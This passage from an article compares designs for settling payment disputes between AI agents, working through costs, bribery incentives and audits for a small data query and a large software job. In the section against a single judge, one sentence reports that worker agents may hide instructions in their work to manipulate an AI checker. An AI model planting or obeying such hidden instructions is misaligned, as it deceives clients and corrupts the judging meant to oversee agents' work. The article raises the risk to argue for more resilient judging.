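Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, plans to use its own blockchain, Arc, to handle disputes over agents' work. In an interview published on 17 October 2026 and reported in EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, chief executive Jeremy Allaire described a system with some form of staking, in which AI jurors or arbitrators would review the work alongside human ones before a decision on payment. Allaire didn't present this as a service already in use, and the article doesn't specify who would appoint the arbitrators or what happens if the humans and AI disagree.

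Circle's *Refund Protocol* describes a simpler system that the company released earlier, an escrow contract in which an arbiter settles disputes without holding the money. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments*, the arbiter can approve refunds only to addresses that the payer chose beforehand. This prevents the arbiter from stealing the payment, but a corrupt one could still refund a client that received good work.

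Other companies are trying to combine payment, escrow and judging. A group of 27 companies launched an open standard called Internet Court in July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

### A 2-dollar query and a 50,000-dollar job

Suppose one client pays $2 for a competitor's current prices and receives last month's. Another pays $50,000 for software that passes all the agreed tests, but complains that it is slow on real data and nearly impossible to maintain. ADRP has the most detailed rules for both cases. The table assumes that the $2 contract allows disputes, because ADRP's lowest tier doesn't.

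| | 2-dollar query | 50,000-dollar job |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Judges | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee, refunded if the client wins | $1 | $1,000 |
| Payment to the judges | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| False complaints lose money if the false-conviction rate is below | 33% | 2% |

The last row applies the earlier formula to a client that forfeits its whole filing fee when it loses. The fee easily deters false complaints about the query, but the $1,000 cap makes it weak protection for the software developer. If the losing client must also pay the judges, the limit for the large job rises to about 4%.

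The fee wouldn't stop an honest client from disputing the query, because the client can expect to gain $1.70 if the panel is accurate. But under ADRP, only the agent's owner or a delegate, such as a compliance team, can file a dispute. At $30 an hour, four minutes of that person's time cost as much as the query. Three Kleros jurors at $5 each would cost $15. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* itself describes after-the-fact disputes as uneconomic for large numbers of small payments, and suggests that a trusted intermediary check the delivery instead.

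Random audits could also work. Suppose sending old prices saves the seller $1, and the market has the accurate judge examine 1% of all queries. The deterrence condition becomes

(0.01 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.1) × *L* > 1

so a conviction has to cost the seller at least $125. An established service with thousands of customers could easily lose that much, but a newly registered one couldn't. If each audit costs $5, it adds 5 cents to the average query.

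The software dispute is worth a person's time, but ADRP's limits are tight. If three judges share the $1,000, each share pays for less than two hours of work by an expert who charges $200 an hour. The parties can submit only 10 megabytes of evidence, which may not be enough for the software and its test data. Stone also suggests limiting a client's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days. Taken literally, that limit would prevent a client with fewer than 200 transactions from disputing anything, even a $50,000 job.

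A staked jury would have to raise its fees and deposits for a case this large. If both were a hundred times as large as in the earlier bribery example, seven jurors would cost $3,500, and a worker would need a reserve of about $7,800 to make the conditional bribe credible, before any appeals.

To avoid a refund, a worker with faked software should be willing to bribe a single accurate judge with up to about $45,000, even before counting the damage to its record. If the judge earns $1,000 a case and has the same discount factor as before, its future fees are worth $19,000. If half of all bribes are discovered, the judge must also post a stake of at least $71,000 to deter it from accepting. A large arbitration firm might have enough future business to lose that it needs no stake. But for a verdict on maintainability, the chance of discovery may be well below half.

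Subcontracting makes this dispute harder to resolve. Under the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the developer is responsible to the client for a subcontractor's faults and then claims against the subcontractor. If the two contracts name different judges, the client's judge may find the code bad while the subcontractor's judge finds it good, and the developer loses both cases. Naming the same judge in both contracts would prevent this, but adding a second opinion would not.

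### The case for a known judge

A known judge charges one fee and can examine confidential code without showing it to a group of strangers. It can explain why it treated two similar cases differently. If it performs badly, its customers know not to hire it again. Fisher and McCormack argue that recourse requires someone to find, a record to examine and a legal system to turn to. Their argument is good, though they run Integra Ledger and the AAA, which sell such services. A juror known only by an account number offers at most the record.

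A recognised arbitrator's award can also apply to money outside the escrow. Legal Context Protocol notes that the 1958 treaty on arbitration covers awards made under the AAA's commercial rules. The client may therefore be able to recover the $50,000 even after the worker has received it.

Suing the judge is harder than this argument suggests, because courts in the United States and many other countries generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions. The loser usually has to ask a court to set the award aside on narrow grounds such as corruption. Losing customers is therefore a more realistic threat to the judge, and for a $2 query it is the only realistic one.

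### The case against relying on one judge

Opponents of a single judge can still object that somebody has to appoint it. The client appoints it under *ERC-8183*, and SwarmSync fills the pool under ADRP. Even without a bribe, the judge has a reason to please whoever brings it the most work. At a fee of 5 per dispute, a client with 1,000 disputes a year brings the judge 5,000, compared with 5 from a worker with one dispute.

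A single judge's mistakes also affect the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few AI models creates a single point of failure, and that workers may hide instructions in their work to manipulate an AI checker. A trick that fools the only judge can be reused on every job. Judges running on different models would limit the damage.

The objection about favouritism is much weaker if both parties have to agree on the judge, or if the judge is drawn at random from a pool that neither side controls. But bias is hard to detect when the dispute is about whether software is easy to maintain, so a bad judge could stay in business for a long time. A jury has an advantage in such disputes if its members reason independently and can't prove to a briber how they voted, but the parties have to show their code to more people.
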